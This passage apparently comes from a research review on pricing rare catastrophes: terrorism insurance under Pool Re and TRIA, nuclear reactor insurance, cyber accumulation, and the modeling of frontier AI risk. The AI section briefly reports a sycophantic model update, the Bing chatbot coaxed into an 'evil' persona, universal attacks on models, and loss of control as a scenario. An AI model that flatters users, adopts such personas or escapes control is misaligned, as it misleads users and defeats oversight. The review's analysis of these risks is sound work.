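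Mogel, in *Terror Pricing Models Eliminate Guesswork*, described an attempt to fill this gap in April 2003. Fortress Global Investigations, a New York security firm founded by former FBI and CIA officials and prosecutors, offered insurers a Terrorism Insurance Risk Profile of individual buildings. Former police officers would inspect ordinary commercial properties, specialists would handle sites such as the Empire State Building, and the firm would score each site. "You can't class-rate terrorism coverage," its president said. AIR was also arranging site-specific analyses with a partner at the time. Mogel names no insurer that used the Fortress profile, so the article is evidence that Fortress offered building-level pricing, but not that any customer paid less because of it.

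Insurers may not have offered discounts for security partly because the savings were so small. At ISO's negotiated top-tier loss cost, a $50 million building has an expected loss of $15,000 a year, so security that cut that loss by 10% would save $1,500. In the Florida example, storm shutters could save about as much on a $207,500 house. Insurers also make no specific charge for roughly a third of the terrorism cover they provide, so that cover has no separate premium to discount.

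Mitchell and Silke noted in 2023 that terrorism models can directly or indirectly create incentives to protect buildings. They also noted that academics had published no research focused on the commercial models. The best-documented attempt to reward security through premiums comes from Britain.

### Pool Re's zones and its security discount

Pool Re reinsures terrorism cover for the British insurers that own it. Each insurer pays its own losses up to a limit, called its retention, and Pool Re pays the rest. Its original tariff, from 1993, divided the country into four zones. Pool Re's *Protecting the future* (2022), a consultation paper for its members, describes the tariff as a "finger in the air". The tariff's designers started from a simplified comparison with fire and explosion risks, and assumed that the Irish Republican Army mainly wanted to attack London and other cities. Pool Re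 had no model to inform its rates until 2015.

Insurers could set their own prices for customers, but according to Pool Re's *Members Note* (2024), the tariff "largely dictated" what businesses paid. Two businesses with offices of equal value in the same zone therefore tended to pay similar amounts, even if one office was much better protected.

In February 2018 Pool Re announced a 5% discount for medium and large businesses that showed good security through its Vulnerability Self-Assessment Tool (VSAT). Insurance Journal reported that a police program for crowded places already offered separate discounts. Pool Re raised the VSAT discount to 7.5% in 2020 and to 10% in October 2022. According to youTalk-insurance's *Pool Re video introducing their Vulnerability Self-Assessment Tool*, a business qualified only if it had at least £50 million of insured property, which could be spread over several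 sites but not consist mainly of homes.

Pool Re's *Vulnerability self-assessment tool*, a web page for customers, explains how a business qualifies for the discount. The business answers multiple-choice questions on topics such as emergency procedures, physical security and staff vetting, and an algorithm compares the answers with official advice. If the business meets the minimum standard, it sends a certificate to its insurer and gets the discount for three years.

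The questionnaire avoided the cost of an inspection but provided weaker verification. The page offers eligible businesses a free one-hour workshop with a security expert and mentions no site visit. Every business that passed got the same 10% discount, so a business that already met the standard got it without changing anything, and going far beyond the standard earned no larger discount.

The 10% discount also saved most customers very little money, so it gave them more reason to fill in a questionnaire than to hire staff. Pool Re's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–2025* (2025) gives premium income of £263.3 million for reinsuring £2.3 trillion of property and business interruption, or about £115 for every £1 million. At that average rate, reinsurance for a £50 million property costs about £5,700 a year, and the discount saves £570. A company would need about £2.2 billion of insured property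 to save £25,000 a year, roughly what one full-time guard earns on the minimum wage. The threshold would be lower in central London, where rates were higher, and wherever insurers added their own charges to the premium.

The tool may have been more useful as advice than as a way to earn a discount. On Pool Re's page, the retailer Next said that the assessment had shown its team where to improve, and did not mention the discount. The property manager JLL said that a landlord it worked for had secured a discount. Pool Re chose both testimonials, so they show only that some customers found the tool useful.

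There is little evidence on uptake. Pool Re reported that by March 2024 it had increased the number of businesses using the tool by 40%, but gave no total. Even a total wouldn't show how many businesses had improved their security in order to pass.

Location affected prices more than security did. In the same month that the discount for passing the security assessment reached 10%, Pool Re cut its rates by about 20% outside central London and by more than 30% in many non-urban areas, Insurance Journal reported.

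### Portfolio pricing since 2025

On April 1, 2025, Pool Re abolished the zones. It now charges each insurer one yearly premium for its whole portfolio, which it calculates with its own terrorism model and then smooths to avoid jumps. The model covers 350,000 postcodes, so it can distinguish between places far more finely than the old tariff did and can account for how closely an insurer's properties cluster.

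Pool Re's new scheme prices risk more finely by location but not by security. Its guide to the scheme (Pool Re, 2024) lists discounts of 3% to 10% for policies that limit the payout at a site to 80% or less of the insured value, but no discount for security. The fixed VSAT discount therefore appears to have ended when the tariff did.

In its launch statement, Pool Re (2025) said that insurers would have more flexibility in pricing terrorism cover for their customers. An insurer can still reward a customer for hiring guards, but if Pool Re's model doesn't account for guards, the insurer's reinsurance premium stays the same and it can pass on only what it saves on the losses it keeps.

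Those losses are growing. According to Pool Re's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–2026* (2026), insurers' combined retentions rose from £275 million before the change to £452 million after it, then to £536 million in April 2026. Losses from small attacks probably fall entirely within these retentions. In March 2026, for example, a fire damaged a north London synagogue and destroyed or damaged three ambulances, and the Treasury certified the fire as an act of terrorism. Higher retentions give insurers more reason to consider whether a customer's gates and cameras would stop an arsonist.

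Pool Re has also begun scoring the sites of about 200 major policyholders by terrorists' intent and capability to attack them, and is adding the results to its model. This should help it distinguish a famous building from an obscure one of the same value. But the scores don't measure how well an owner has protected a site.

A newer assessment tool, TERRA, does cover protection. It grades a business's sites against official guidance and produces an evidence pack to show insurers, according to Wells (2026) in *Pool Re launches TERRA to help policyholders manage terrorism risk*. Wells mentions no fixed discount. Pool Re's chief underwriting officer, Jonathan Gray, said in its 2026 report that he could see underwriters using a security rating if the security industry introduced a recognized one. He expected such a rating to influence some decisions but not to change the market fundamentally.

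Pool Re's newest discount is meant to extend coverage rather than improve security. Since April 2026, Pool Re has charged insurers less if they include terrorism cover as standard in policies for small and medium-sized businesses. About 95% of these businesses have no terrorism insurance, so no security discount could influence them. The Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act, known as Martyn's Law, will require public venues to prepare for attacks after its implementation period ends in early 2027.

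### When protection moves the attack

Rewarding protection may be undesirable, though this account has so far assumed otherwise. Lakdawalla and Zanjani argued that owners may already have too much reason to protect themselves, because an owner who pays for guards ignores the extra danger to the neighbors if terrorists switch targets. They added that visible caution can hurt national prestige if it looks like giving in to terrorists. Subsidized insurance gives owners less reason to protect themselves, which is normally an argument against a subsidy but could be an argument for one here.

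In an invented example, terrorists successfully attack one of two identical towers once every 50 years on average, causing $100 million of damage, so each owner has an expected loss of $1 million a year. Guards cost $400,000 a year per tower. If only one owner hires them, the terrorists always attack the other tower. The first owner's expected loss falls to zero and the neighbor's doubles to $2 million a year, so the neighbor hires guards too. Both towers are then equally likely to be the target again, and the owners together spend $800,000 a year on guards without reducing their expected losses.

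If insurers priced each tower at its expected loss, hiring guards would cut an owner's premium by $1 million, so an accurate discount would encourage this waste. If the government paid 80% of every loss without charging for it, guards would cut the premium by only $200,000, and neither owner would hire them.

The conclusion changes if guards stop some attacks altogether. The table gives the combined yearly cost of damage and guards.

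| | Guards only move attacks | Guards at both towers stop half of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither tower has guards | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Both towers have guards | $2.8 million | $1.8 million |

In the right-hand column, guards are worth their cost, but with an 80% subsidy they would save an owner at most $300,000 a year, so neither owner would hire them. The subsidy would then cost society $200,000 a year. In this example, guards at both towers are worthwhile if they stop more than 40% of attacks. The Istanbul bombings suggest that some terrorists switch targets, but one case can't show whether guards usually stop more than about that share of attacks.

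Some kinds of protection reduce harm without diverting attacks to other targets. Mogel reports that engineers put adhesive film on windows at the FBI building to keep flying glass from injuring people in an explosion. Terrorists are unlikely to notice the film, so it gives them little reason to choose another target. Barriers that keep a truck bomb away from a tower can also protect the buildings around it, but the tower's owner has too little reason to pay for that benefit. Lakdawalla and Zanjani's argument is therefore strongest for visible security that protects a single building. It is not a reason to withhold discounts for stronger walls and windows, which are the features that RMS and Touchstone come closest to including.

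An insurer that covered both towers would have better incentives than either owner, because it would save money if guards stopped an attack but not if they moved it from one tower to the other. Lakdawalla and Talley reached a similar conclusion when they studied whether lawsuits could encourage the right precautions. They found that the ideal liability rules would often make unlikely defendants pay unlikely plaintiffs, and suggested that a mutual public insurance pool for potential targets, along with direct compensation for victims, might work better.

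Pool Re comes fairly close to such a pool, and it pays for measures that could lower the total risk. With the Home Office, it funds a program to remove medical and research equipment containing caesium-137, a radioactive material that terrorists could use in a bomb. Removing it protects every possible target, although terrorists might switch to another weapon. The VSAT discount, by contrast, applied to any business that met the standard, even if its security only diverted attacks to other targets.

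### How much the backstop weakens the incentive

Critics of a free backstop make the opposite argument to Lakdawalla and Zanjani's. If taxpayers cover part of the loss, insurers have less reason to reward protection and owners less reason to pay for it. Economists call this moral hazard. Both arguments depend on how much of the expected loss the government bears.

RMS calculated that American insurers bore more than 80% of the expected loss under TRIA's earlier terms. If the government's share in the two-tower example were 20% instead of 80%, guards would cut an owner's premium by $800,000, twice what they cost. The smaller insurer in the three-event example, which bears 56% of its expected loss, could offer a saving of $560,000. On these figures, the backstop would neither prevent a wasteful race to hire guards nor discourage owners from hiring useful ones. It could still discourage protection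 that is only just worth its cost, or whose benefit comes mostly from preventing very large losses.

A premium that ignores security has a much stronger effect. If an owner has full insurance at such a premium, hiring guards doesn't lower it, with or without a backstop. The owner may still hire guards to protect staff, attract tenants or avoid losses that insurance doesn't cover.

Charging for the backstop would not by itself restore the reward for protection. Pool Re pays the British Treasury half of its premiums and a quarter of its surplus, which came to £215.4 million in 2024–25. This formula does not directly depend on any one customer's security, so a business that installs barriers gains nothing from it unless Pool Re or the business's own insurer lowers its price.

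Changes to TRIA might make it possible to measure moral hazard. Deductibles have risen since 2003, leaving some insurers responsible for much more of their expected loss than others. If the backstop discourages protection, security spending should have risen most among those insurers' customers. A researcher would need to know each building's security spending, its insurer, and whether that insurer charged less for better security. If the insurer didn't, the study could find no effect even though the backstop had weakened the insurer's reason to offer a discount.

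## Two other perils priced on thin records: nuclear accidents and cyber catastrophes

American nuclear insurers began with almost no past claims. They inspect each customer and adjust the premium for what they find, which terrorism insurers mostly did not do. Cyber insurers have plenty of small claims but have never paid for a catastrophe as large as the ones their models simulate. Comparing these perils with terrorism helps to separate the problems terrorists create from those that come with any short loss history.

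### Inspecting reactors

In the 1950s, power companies were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry liability cover and capped what they could owe after an accident. Insurers pooled their money to provide this cover through what is now American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the only pool that sells it in the United States.

*The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how the pool works. In 2019 it had 23 member insurers, which each took a fixed share of premiums and losses and passed about a third of the combined risk to others. If damages exceed ANI's limit, reactor owners must pay for one another's accidents. This brought the total available in 2020 to about $13.4 billion, of which ANI supplied $450 million, or 3.4%. The law capped liability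 at that total.

Engineers from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) visit the plants. According to Trout, their findings determine an engineering rating factor, which can add a surcharge to a site's base premium. The factor correlates with the NRC's reports and with a usually private safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own inspection body. This suggests that the insurers can tell well-run plants from badly run ones. But the correlation isn't independent confirmation, because ANI's *Engineering for Safety* describes open communication with the NRC and INPO to avoid duplicating work. It also doesn't show whether any owner improved a plant to avoid the surcharge.

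Most of the difference between premiums probably had other causes. In *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981) give a range of $273,000 to $750,000 a year for liability cover on a single reactor, which they attribute mainly to the reactor's size and the people and property around it.

Inspections are easier to justify for reactors than for office towers. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the NRC, so a $50,000 inspection would cost less than 5% of the premium. For the $50 million building with an expected terrorism loss of $15,000 a year, the same inspection would cost more than three years of expected losses. Making one reactor safer also doesn't make an accident at another plant more likely, so a nuclear insurer can reward safety without shifting risk from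 one customer to another.

### One serious accident in 400 reactor-years

Trout considers nuclear insurance a success at pricing a rare catastrophe, and the main evidence is the rate that Chernick and colleagues inferred from premiums. They worked backwards from the price:

implied yearly rate = premium × share left after expenses × share of losses that come from the largest accidents / payout for such an accident

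For property cover, the lowest premium was $1 million a year, 70% of it remained after expenses, the largest accidents accounted for 75% of losses, and the most the insurers would pay was $300 million. The formula gives 0.00175, or one such accident in 571 reactor-years. The highest premium, $1.75 million, gives one in 327. Similar calculations for liability cover, and adjustments for interest and refunds, led to a final estimate of about one in 400, with extremes of one in 750 and one in 200.

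The government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000. Trout concludes that the insurers were closer to the truth. But the premiums date from 1981, two years after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By February 1981, American reactors of the standard type had run for 517 reactor-years and had one accident that permanently closed a reactor. An insurer could have reached a rate close to one in 400 without foresight, by dividing that one accident by the reactor-years. The two estimates also cover different events, because Chernick and colleagues studied accidents that force an owner to decommission a reactor, with or without a full core melt.

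Premiums from before the accident make a fairer test. *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood 1981) uses figures that Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, presented in 1973 at a licensing hearing for the Three Mile Island plant. At the time, insurers charged $32,500 for the first $1 million of liability cover on a typical reactor, and less for each further million. For cover between $20 million and $40 million, they charged $1,625 per million. Expenses took 42% of that, leaving $942.50 per million for losses, an implied rate of one in 1,060.

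The Three Mile Island accident happened after about 500 reactor-years, and insurers had settled liability claims from it for $25 million, which is within that band. Wood estimated that the insurers' rate was too low by a factor of two. The Reactor Safety Study implied one accident of that size in 33,000 reactor-years, which was too low by a factor of 66. According to Chernick and colleagues, the insurers had also reserved $50 million for further claims. If they paid all of it, the accident would belong in a higher band, where the insurers' implied rate was one in 1,700 reactor-years. That is still far closer to the actual record than the Reactor Safety Study's rate.

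This comparison assumes that insurers charged nothing for bearing risk, which Wood doubted. The assumption matters a great deal, as the table shows by applying the reinsurers' rule from the first section, a risk load of 20% of the standard deviation, to the same $942.50.

| Risk load in the 1973 price | Implied rate of such an accident | Chance of at least one in 500 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
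| None | 1 in 1,060 | 38% |
| 20% of the standard deviation, for a pool of 40 identical reactors | 1 in 2,850 | 16% |
| 20% of the standard deviation, for one reactor by itself | 1 in 47,000 | 1% |

An insurer that thought about each reactor separately could have charged this price while being more optimistic than the government. The middle row is more plausible because a pool exists to spread risk, and on that assumption the insurers still did much better than the Reactor Safety Study. Refunds weaken the case somewhat. After ten years, ANI returned any part of the loss premium that it hadn't needed, and Denenberg's calculation doesn't account for this, so even the middle row may overstate the rate insurers had in mind.

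For larger accidents, the price hardly reflected an estimate of the risk. Above $40 million of cover, it stopped falling and stayed at $1,000 per million, although bigger accidents are presumably rarer. The pools' general manager explained that no company would tie up its resources for less. Chernick and colleagues had set the risk load at zero because a total loss, after reinsurance abroad, would cost the industry only about 4% of a year's profits. That is a good argument for charging no risk load, but the manager's remark is better evidence of how insurers actually set the price.

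Trout cites Taylor (1992), *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*, in the insurers' favor, though the review does not mention them. Taylor reported how NRC staff estimated the chance that each recorded near-miss would have led to core damage, then added up the results by year. The totals fell sharply after the 1970s. Taylor considered the trend sound but warned of "large uncertainties" in the absolute level, which is the number needed to judge the insurers.

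An earlier study of near-misses did produce such a number. It put severe core damage at 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, or between one in 590 and one in 220, according to a memo from the NRC (1982). INPO replied that this was 30 times too high, according to a letter in the files of the NRC (1983). Dividing by 30 gives between one in 17,600 and one in 6,700, most of the way back to the government's original estimate. INPO had an interest in a low figure, but it also took account of repairs made since Three Mile Island, so the two estimates are not fully comparable.

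Later experience counts against one in 400 as a lasting rate. The United States has had at least 70 power reactors running since 1981, for a total of more than 3,000 reactor-years, without another accident like Three Mile Island. At one in 400, about eight such accidents would be expected, and the chance of none would be below one in 1,000. Either the rate was always lower or safety improved a great deal, and Taylor gives reasons to believe the second. For instance, changes to one emergency cooling system made it between five and 100 times more reliable.

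Liability premiums show little sign of that improvement. In 1981 the average reactor paid $380,000 for $160 million of cover, or $2,375 per million. In 2025 the $1.1 million premium bought $500 million of cover, which the American Nuclear Society gives as the current requirement. That is $2,200 per million, a fall of 7%. Refunds may have lowered the final cost by more than that. Even so, the danger fell several-fold, so the price probably reflects the cost of capital more than the chance of an accident.

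Nuclear insurers did not panic after Three Mile Island as insurers did after September 11. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, liability prices rose only modestly and the pool raised its limit from $140 million to $160 million. The comparison is slightly too favorable to them, since liability payments and reserves totaled about $78 million, just over half of the old limit. But the property insurers expected to pay their full $300 million, and they kept selling cover too. Nuclear insurers had charged for the peril from the beginning and knew the most they could lose, neither of which was true of terrorism in 2001.

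### Mapping shared suppliers

A terrorism insurer can find its accumulations by drawing circles on a map. In cyber insurance, customers on different continents can suffer outages or attacks at the same time because they rent computers from the same cloud company or run the same program. Cyber modelers therefore list suppliers and count the policyholders that depend on each one. They find these connections through insurers' questionnaires and scans of customers' internet-facing systems. The model then simulates an outage at a supplier, or malware spreading through a shared program, and applies each policy's terms to the damage.

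In a hypothetical example, an insurer covers 1,000 companies, 300 of which rely on the same cloud provider. During an outage, each of the 300 loses $10,000 an hour, and the policies cover only losses after the first eight hours. A 24-hour outage costs the insurer $160,000 per affected company, or $48 million. A 12-hour outage is half as long but costs a quarter as much, $12 million.

For malware, the modeler instead has to estimate how many customers run the vulnerable program, how many haven't installed the fix, and how long repairs will take. If 600 customers run the program, a quarter of them are infected, and each infected customer claims $1 million, the insurer pays $150 million.

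The yearly rates are again hard to estimate. Attackers adapt to defenses, as terrorists do, and the technology changes so fast that an attack from ten years ago may be a poor guide to the next one. The reinsurer Gen Re wrote in August 2026 that the market's accumulation models use estimated distributions for part of the exposure and assumptions for the rest.

Trout collected published estimates of a cyber catastrophe, which range from about $24 billion to more than $1 trillion.

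| Year of estimate | What it measures | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Insured losses worldwide, return period not defined | £20 billion |
| 2019 | Insured losses in the US, chosen scenarios | $23.8 billion |
| 2022 | Insured losses in the UK, chosen scenarios | £29 billion |
| 2023 | Insured losses in the US, 1-in-250-year | $30 billion |
| 2018 | Economic losses of financial firms worldwide, 1-in-100-year | $270–350 billion |
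| 2015 | Economic losses in the US over five years, chosen scenarios | $1,024 billion |
| 2023 | Economic losses in the US over five years, chosen scenarios | $1,100 billion |

Trout suggests that the estimates may be within a factor of ten of each other after allowing for differences in what they measure. That seems right, and the two estimates of insured losses in the United States differ by only 26%. But one comes from selected scenarios and the other from a model with yearly rates, so their closeness may be a coincidence. The estimate for insured losses in Britain is also higher than either US figure, which is odd given how much larger the American economy is.

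### Good years and the missing catastrophe

Two events have tested the market so far. The NotPetya malware of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and estimates of the insured loss run from $400 million to $1.5 billion. Trout judges insurers mainly by their loss ratios, or claims divided by premiums, which insurers usually aim to keep between 40% and 60%. American cyber insurers had a ratio of 32.4% in 2017, lower than in the years before. Only about 5% of the specialist insurers that cover the most complex risks had ratios above 100% between 2015 and 2017. Early reports after the CrowdStrike failure showed no large rise in premiums. Trout concludes that insurers had successfully priced in such events.

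The 32.4% loss ratio on cyber policies is not evidence that anyone had priced NotPetya. If the whole $3 billion loss had fallen on those policies, their premiums would have had to exceed $9 billion, far more than American cyber insurers collected at the time. Most of the loss must have fallen abroad or on other kinds of insurance. The drug company Merck, for example, claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies, and its insurers fought the claim for years before settling. NotPetya was in large part a loss from silent cover, much as September 11 had been.

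Neither NotPetya nor the CrowdStrike outage came close to the modeled catastrophe, a 1-in-250-year loss estimated at $30 billion. NotPetya cost a tenth of that, and the outage at most a twentieth. Loss ratios should be good in years without a catastrophe, whether or not premiums are high enough to pay for one.

A hypothetical example from Gen Re illustrates how little insurers can infer from such years. An insurer has 10,000 policies, each with a premium of $15,000 and a limit of $2 million. Ordinary incidents cost it $50 million a year out of $150 million in premiums, a loss ratio of 33%, which is close to the real figure for 2017. But 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and if an attacker compromised it, the insurer could owe as much as $8 billion. Gen Re declines to estimate the probability of this, so the table shows results for three assumed probabilities.

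| Rate of the shared failure | Chance of none in ten years | True long-run loss ratio | The same, if policies pay at most $100,000 for a shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 years | 98% | 44% | 34% |
| 1 in 100 years | 90% | 87% | 36% |
| 1 in 50 years | 82% | 140% | 39% |

The insurer will probably report 33% each year for ten years whether it has priced the risk well, as in the first row, or is slowly going bankrupt, as in the last. The third column is a worst case, because losses would reach $8 billion only if every affected customer claimed the full limit, but a loss half as large would raise the same doubt.

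Loss ratios jumped in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes this to the pandemic, which sent employees home to poorly protected computers, and counts the jump as a failure to foresee pandemics instead of a failure to price cyber risk. This is too generous, because a cyber insurer has to pay for attacks whatever made them easier, and if every bad year is blamed on another peril, the record on cyber will always look good. Trout acknowledges that loss ratios are weak evidence of whether insurers charge riskier customers more, and that profits have depended on careful exclusions as well as accurate prices.

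### Limiting the loss in the contract

Gen Re's approach is to leave the extreme tail out of the rate and deal with it in the policy wording. The last column of the table shows why this appeals to insurers. If each policy pays at most $100,000 for a failure at a shared software supplier, the worst loss from such a failure drops from $8 billion to $400 million, or 267% of a year's premiums. A tenfold error in the rate would then have little effect on the insurer.

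Adding the ordinary claims brings the total to 300%. Reinsurance contracts commonly cap losses at around 300% of the premium the reinsurer receives, so many reinsurers would stop paying at about that point. The industry's model wording defines a widespread event by the number of outside computer systems affected, with a suggested minimum of five. Even if an insurer has missed a shared supplier on its map, one event could cost it no more than $1 billion across all 10,000 policies. Ulrich's limits on terrorism exposure also capped losses without requiring an estimate of their probability.

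Lloyd's of London requires the separate cyberattack policies sold in its market to exclude losses from state-backed attacks, on top of any exclusion for war. The wording must include a sound basis for attributing an attack to a state. Such a clause might exclude an attack like NotPetya, which the American and British governments blamed on Russia.

These limits protect the insurer by leaving the loss with its customers. In Gen Re's example, 4,000 companies that could have claimed $8 billion would bear up to $7.6 billion themselves. By contrast, terrorism insurers could pass their largest losses to the government under TRIA, and other reactor owners cover losses above what nuclear insurers pay. The limits also give customers little reason to avoid a supplier that everyone else uses, because the premium no longer reflects much of the cost of that supplier's failure.

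### Risks that insurers recognize

Based on these and other cases, Trout distinguishes known unknowns from unknown unknowns. Known unknowns are risks that insurers recognize without being sure how likely or how large they are, such as reactor accidents, cyber catastrophes and, for life insurers, pandemics. Trout finds that insurers price these competently but failed badly with unknown unknowns, which are risks they had never considered, such as terrorism on the scale of September 11 or the effect of lockdowns on business interruption claims. Trout adds that governments and businesses did no better.

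The COVID-19 pandemic provides the strongest evidence for this because it was a real catastrophe that hit several kinds of insurance at once. Life insurers had included pandemics in their models and capital requirements, and they came through fairly well. Property insurers took heavy losses from business interruption. But life insurers also had long records of deaths and past epidemics, so the data may have helped them as much as having considered the risk in advance. Nuclear and cyber insurers are in a position closer to that of terrorism insurers after 2001, and they have not yet faced a loss that would test their estimates of extreme losses.

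It is also easier to tell the two groups apart afterwards. American insurers had paid for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and still charged almost nothing for terrorism cover. Many of the property insurers that lost money on lockdowns had recognized the risk of a pandemic and believed their policy wording excluded it, until courts ruled against them. Gen Re now recommends that insurers use policy wording to deal with cyber risk too.

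## What a catastrophe model of frontier AI would need

An insurer could cap its AI losses in the policy wording, as Gen Re recommends for cyber risk, without estimating how likely they are. To charge customers for the expected loss, it would need a model with the same four modules as a hurricane model: an event catalog with yearly rates, a vulnerability function, exposure data and financial terms. By December 2026, researchers and modeling firms had drafted lists of events and several methods for estimating their likelihood, but much of the exposure data did not exist.

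### Events that hit many customers at once

A catastrophe model is for failures that produce many claims together, rather than a small loss to one policyholder, such as when a chatbot promises a refund its owner doesn't owe. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes how such failures could affect companies that use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision.

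| Source of correlated loss | How one cause reaches many policyholders | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model providers | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of deployments, so a flaw in one model can spread to every product built on it | In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update after a week because the model had become too flattering |
| Shared cloud companies and software | Three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing that agents run on | One flaw could have leaked customer data from every agent on a Salesforce product |
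| Universal vulnerabilities | One attack works on most models, or on a protocol that most agents use | Demonstrations only |
| Interacting agents | Agents react to one another and small errors grow, as in a stock market flash crash | Experiments and minor cases |
| Legal shifts | One court ruling makes many policyholders liable | Unexpected rulings helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s |

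A failure at a model provider is the closest to an ordinary catalog event, because cyber modelers already simulate outages at cloud companies. Its size is limited because providers run several model families that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup provider. But a backup helps only if somebody notices the failure, and an agent can appear to work normally while it produces plausible wrong answers.

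Failures caused by interacting agents are much harder to catalog. In early 2023, people coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into acting evil and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts while answering other users, which made the evil persona easier to bring out. A modeler would have struggled to list that loop before it happened. Trout and colleagues estimate that no more than fifty people in the world study such failures full-time.

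*AI Catastrophe Risk*, from the modeling firm CyberCube, sorts AI risks into six "event families", including failures in an AI system's output, physical perils, attacks by adversaries and supply-chain breakdowns. An insurer can use these families to check for gaps but can't calculate a loss from a family alone. A supply-chain breakdown could be a two-hour outage or a flaw that corrupts records for six months, so a modeler has to specify each version and give it a rate. Trout and colleagues ask modeling firms for scenarios this detailed, including 1-in-100-year or 1-in-250-year losses.

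They treat three extreme cases separately: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and loss of control over AI systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible "within months or years". Insurers could reuse much of their terrorism models for such an attack, because a given germ, released in the same way, does the same damage whether or not AI helped to make it.

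But AI could greatly change the frequency of attacks. By the earlier estimates based on RMS's figures, a lone attacker is about 15 times as likely to escape detection as a group of ten. If AI advice could replace the other nine people, undetected attacks could increase by the same factor. That is an upper estimate, because plotters also need people to obtain and handle materials. No existing model provides a comparable starting point for loss of control.

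### Scenario writers and underwriters

In its yearly survey, the US Treasury already asks terrorism insurers to estimate losses from an invented disaster. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centers in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider, which restores service within a week. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar survey for AI catastrophes. They put the cost of the whole terrorism program at $4 million to $7 million a year, and argue that underwriters would keep people from exaggerating the danger by giving less weight to implausible scenarios. The Treasury's survey gives underwriters no way to do that, because it covers only the cost of an attack, not its likelihood.

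Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, add the missing probabilities. They divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. One team writes detailed stories about disasters, which moves events out of the unimagined group. Underwriters then estimate each event's yearly rate and loss. The stories also show where someone could have stopped the disaster, which is useful even if the estimates are poor.

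The mathematics starts from a standard insurance model, the compound Poisson process:

total loss up to time *t* = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ

Here *n* is the number of disasters so far. They arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, and each *Z* is the loss from one of them, with an average of ξ. The expected loss per year is therefore λ × ξ, which is the average annual loss from the first section. For disasters that have happened, an analyst can estimate λ as the number of events divided by the years of record, and ξ as their average cost. For imagined disasters, the underwriters supply both numbers:

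estimated yearly loss = λξ for observed events + sum of λₖξₖ for each imagined event *k*

An analyst who skips the exercise might still notice imagined risk *k* with probability πₖ. On average, that analyst's estimate differs from the full one by

bias = sum of (πₖ − 1) × λₖ × ξₖ

which is negative whenever the analyst might miss something.

Suppose an insurer's past AI incidents cost $6 million a year. Its model then adds a failure at a model provider, with an annual rate of 0.01 and a loss of $600 million, and a contagious attack on agents, with an annual rate of 0.004 and a loss of $1 billion. These add $6 million and $4 million to the expected annual loss, raising the estimate to $16 million. An analyst with a 25% chance of noticing each new risk would estimate $8.5 million on average, a bias of −$7.5 million.

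However, the formula measures bias relative to the underwriters' own estimate, which may be wrong. If both rates in the example are ten times too high, the true cost is $7 million a year, and the analyst who skipped the exercise is closer to it. Leaving out scenarios lowers the estimate, but including them doesn't necessarily make it more accurate.

Carpenter and colleagues do allow for errors in the estimated losses. If these errors average zero and have a variance of σ², the expected loss stays the same but the variance of the yearly loss rises by λσ². For example, if the $600 million estimate has a standard error of $300 million, the standard deviation of the yearly loss from that event rises from $60 million to $67 million. An insurer that sets its risk load at 20% of the standard deviation would then raise it from $12 million to $13.4 million. This increase is small compared with the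 effect of a tenfold error in the rate.

The proposal also addresses panic by having the writers and underwriters work separately, so that the underwriters can read a frightening story skeptically and give it a low rate. In the model, this improves the estimate if the underwriters lower the rate fast enough as the imagined loss grows. That real underwriters would do so is an assumption, and like AIR's counterterrorism panel, they would have few large events to learn from. The proposal is therefore more useful for adding events to a catalog than for estimating their rates.

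### Breaking AI-assisted attacks into steps

The organization SaferAI has gone furthest in putting numbers on the likelihood of AI misuse. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each uses the same formula:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

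They break the chance of success into steps, such as getting into a network and moving between its computers, and multiply the probabilities, as AIR did for terrorist plots. In an invented example, 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $500,000 of damage, so annual damage is $20 million. If AI raises the number of groups, the attempts per group and the success rate by half each, and the damage per success by a fifth, annual damage rises to $81 million, about four times as much.

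The modelers first estimated each factor for attackers without AI, using past data. They then asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve hacking problems up to a given difficulty. The problems came from two public tests, one of puzzles and one of real software flaws. The experts covered only one of the nine models, for ransomware attacks on small companies, which required about 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight models, the modelers used a language model to simulate five different experts.

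The AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine models. For the ransomware model, human experts sometimes estimated an increase more than ten times as large as simulated experts did. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because they had ignored the baseline. Murray and his coauthors advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and publish them so that others can see where they disagree.

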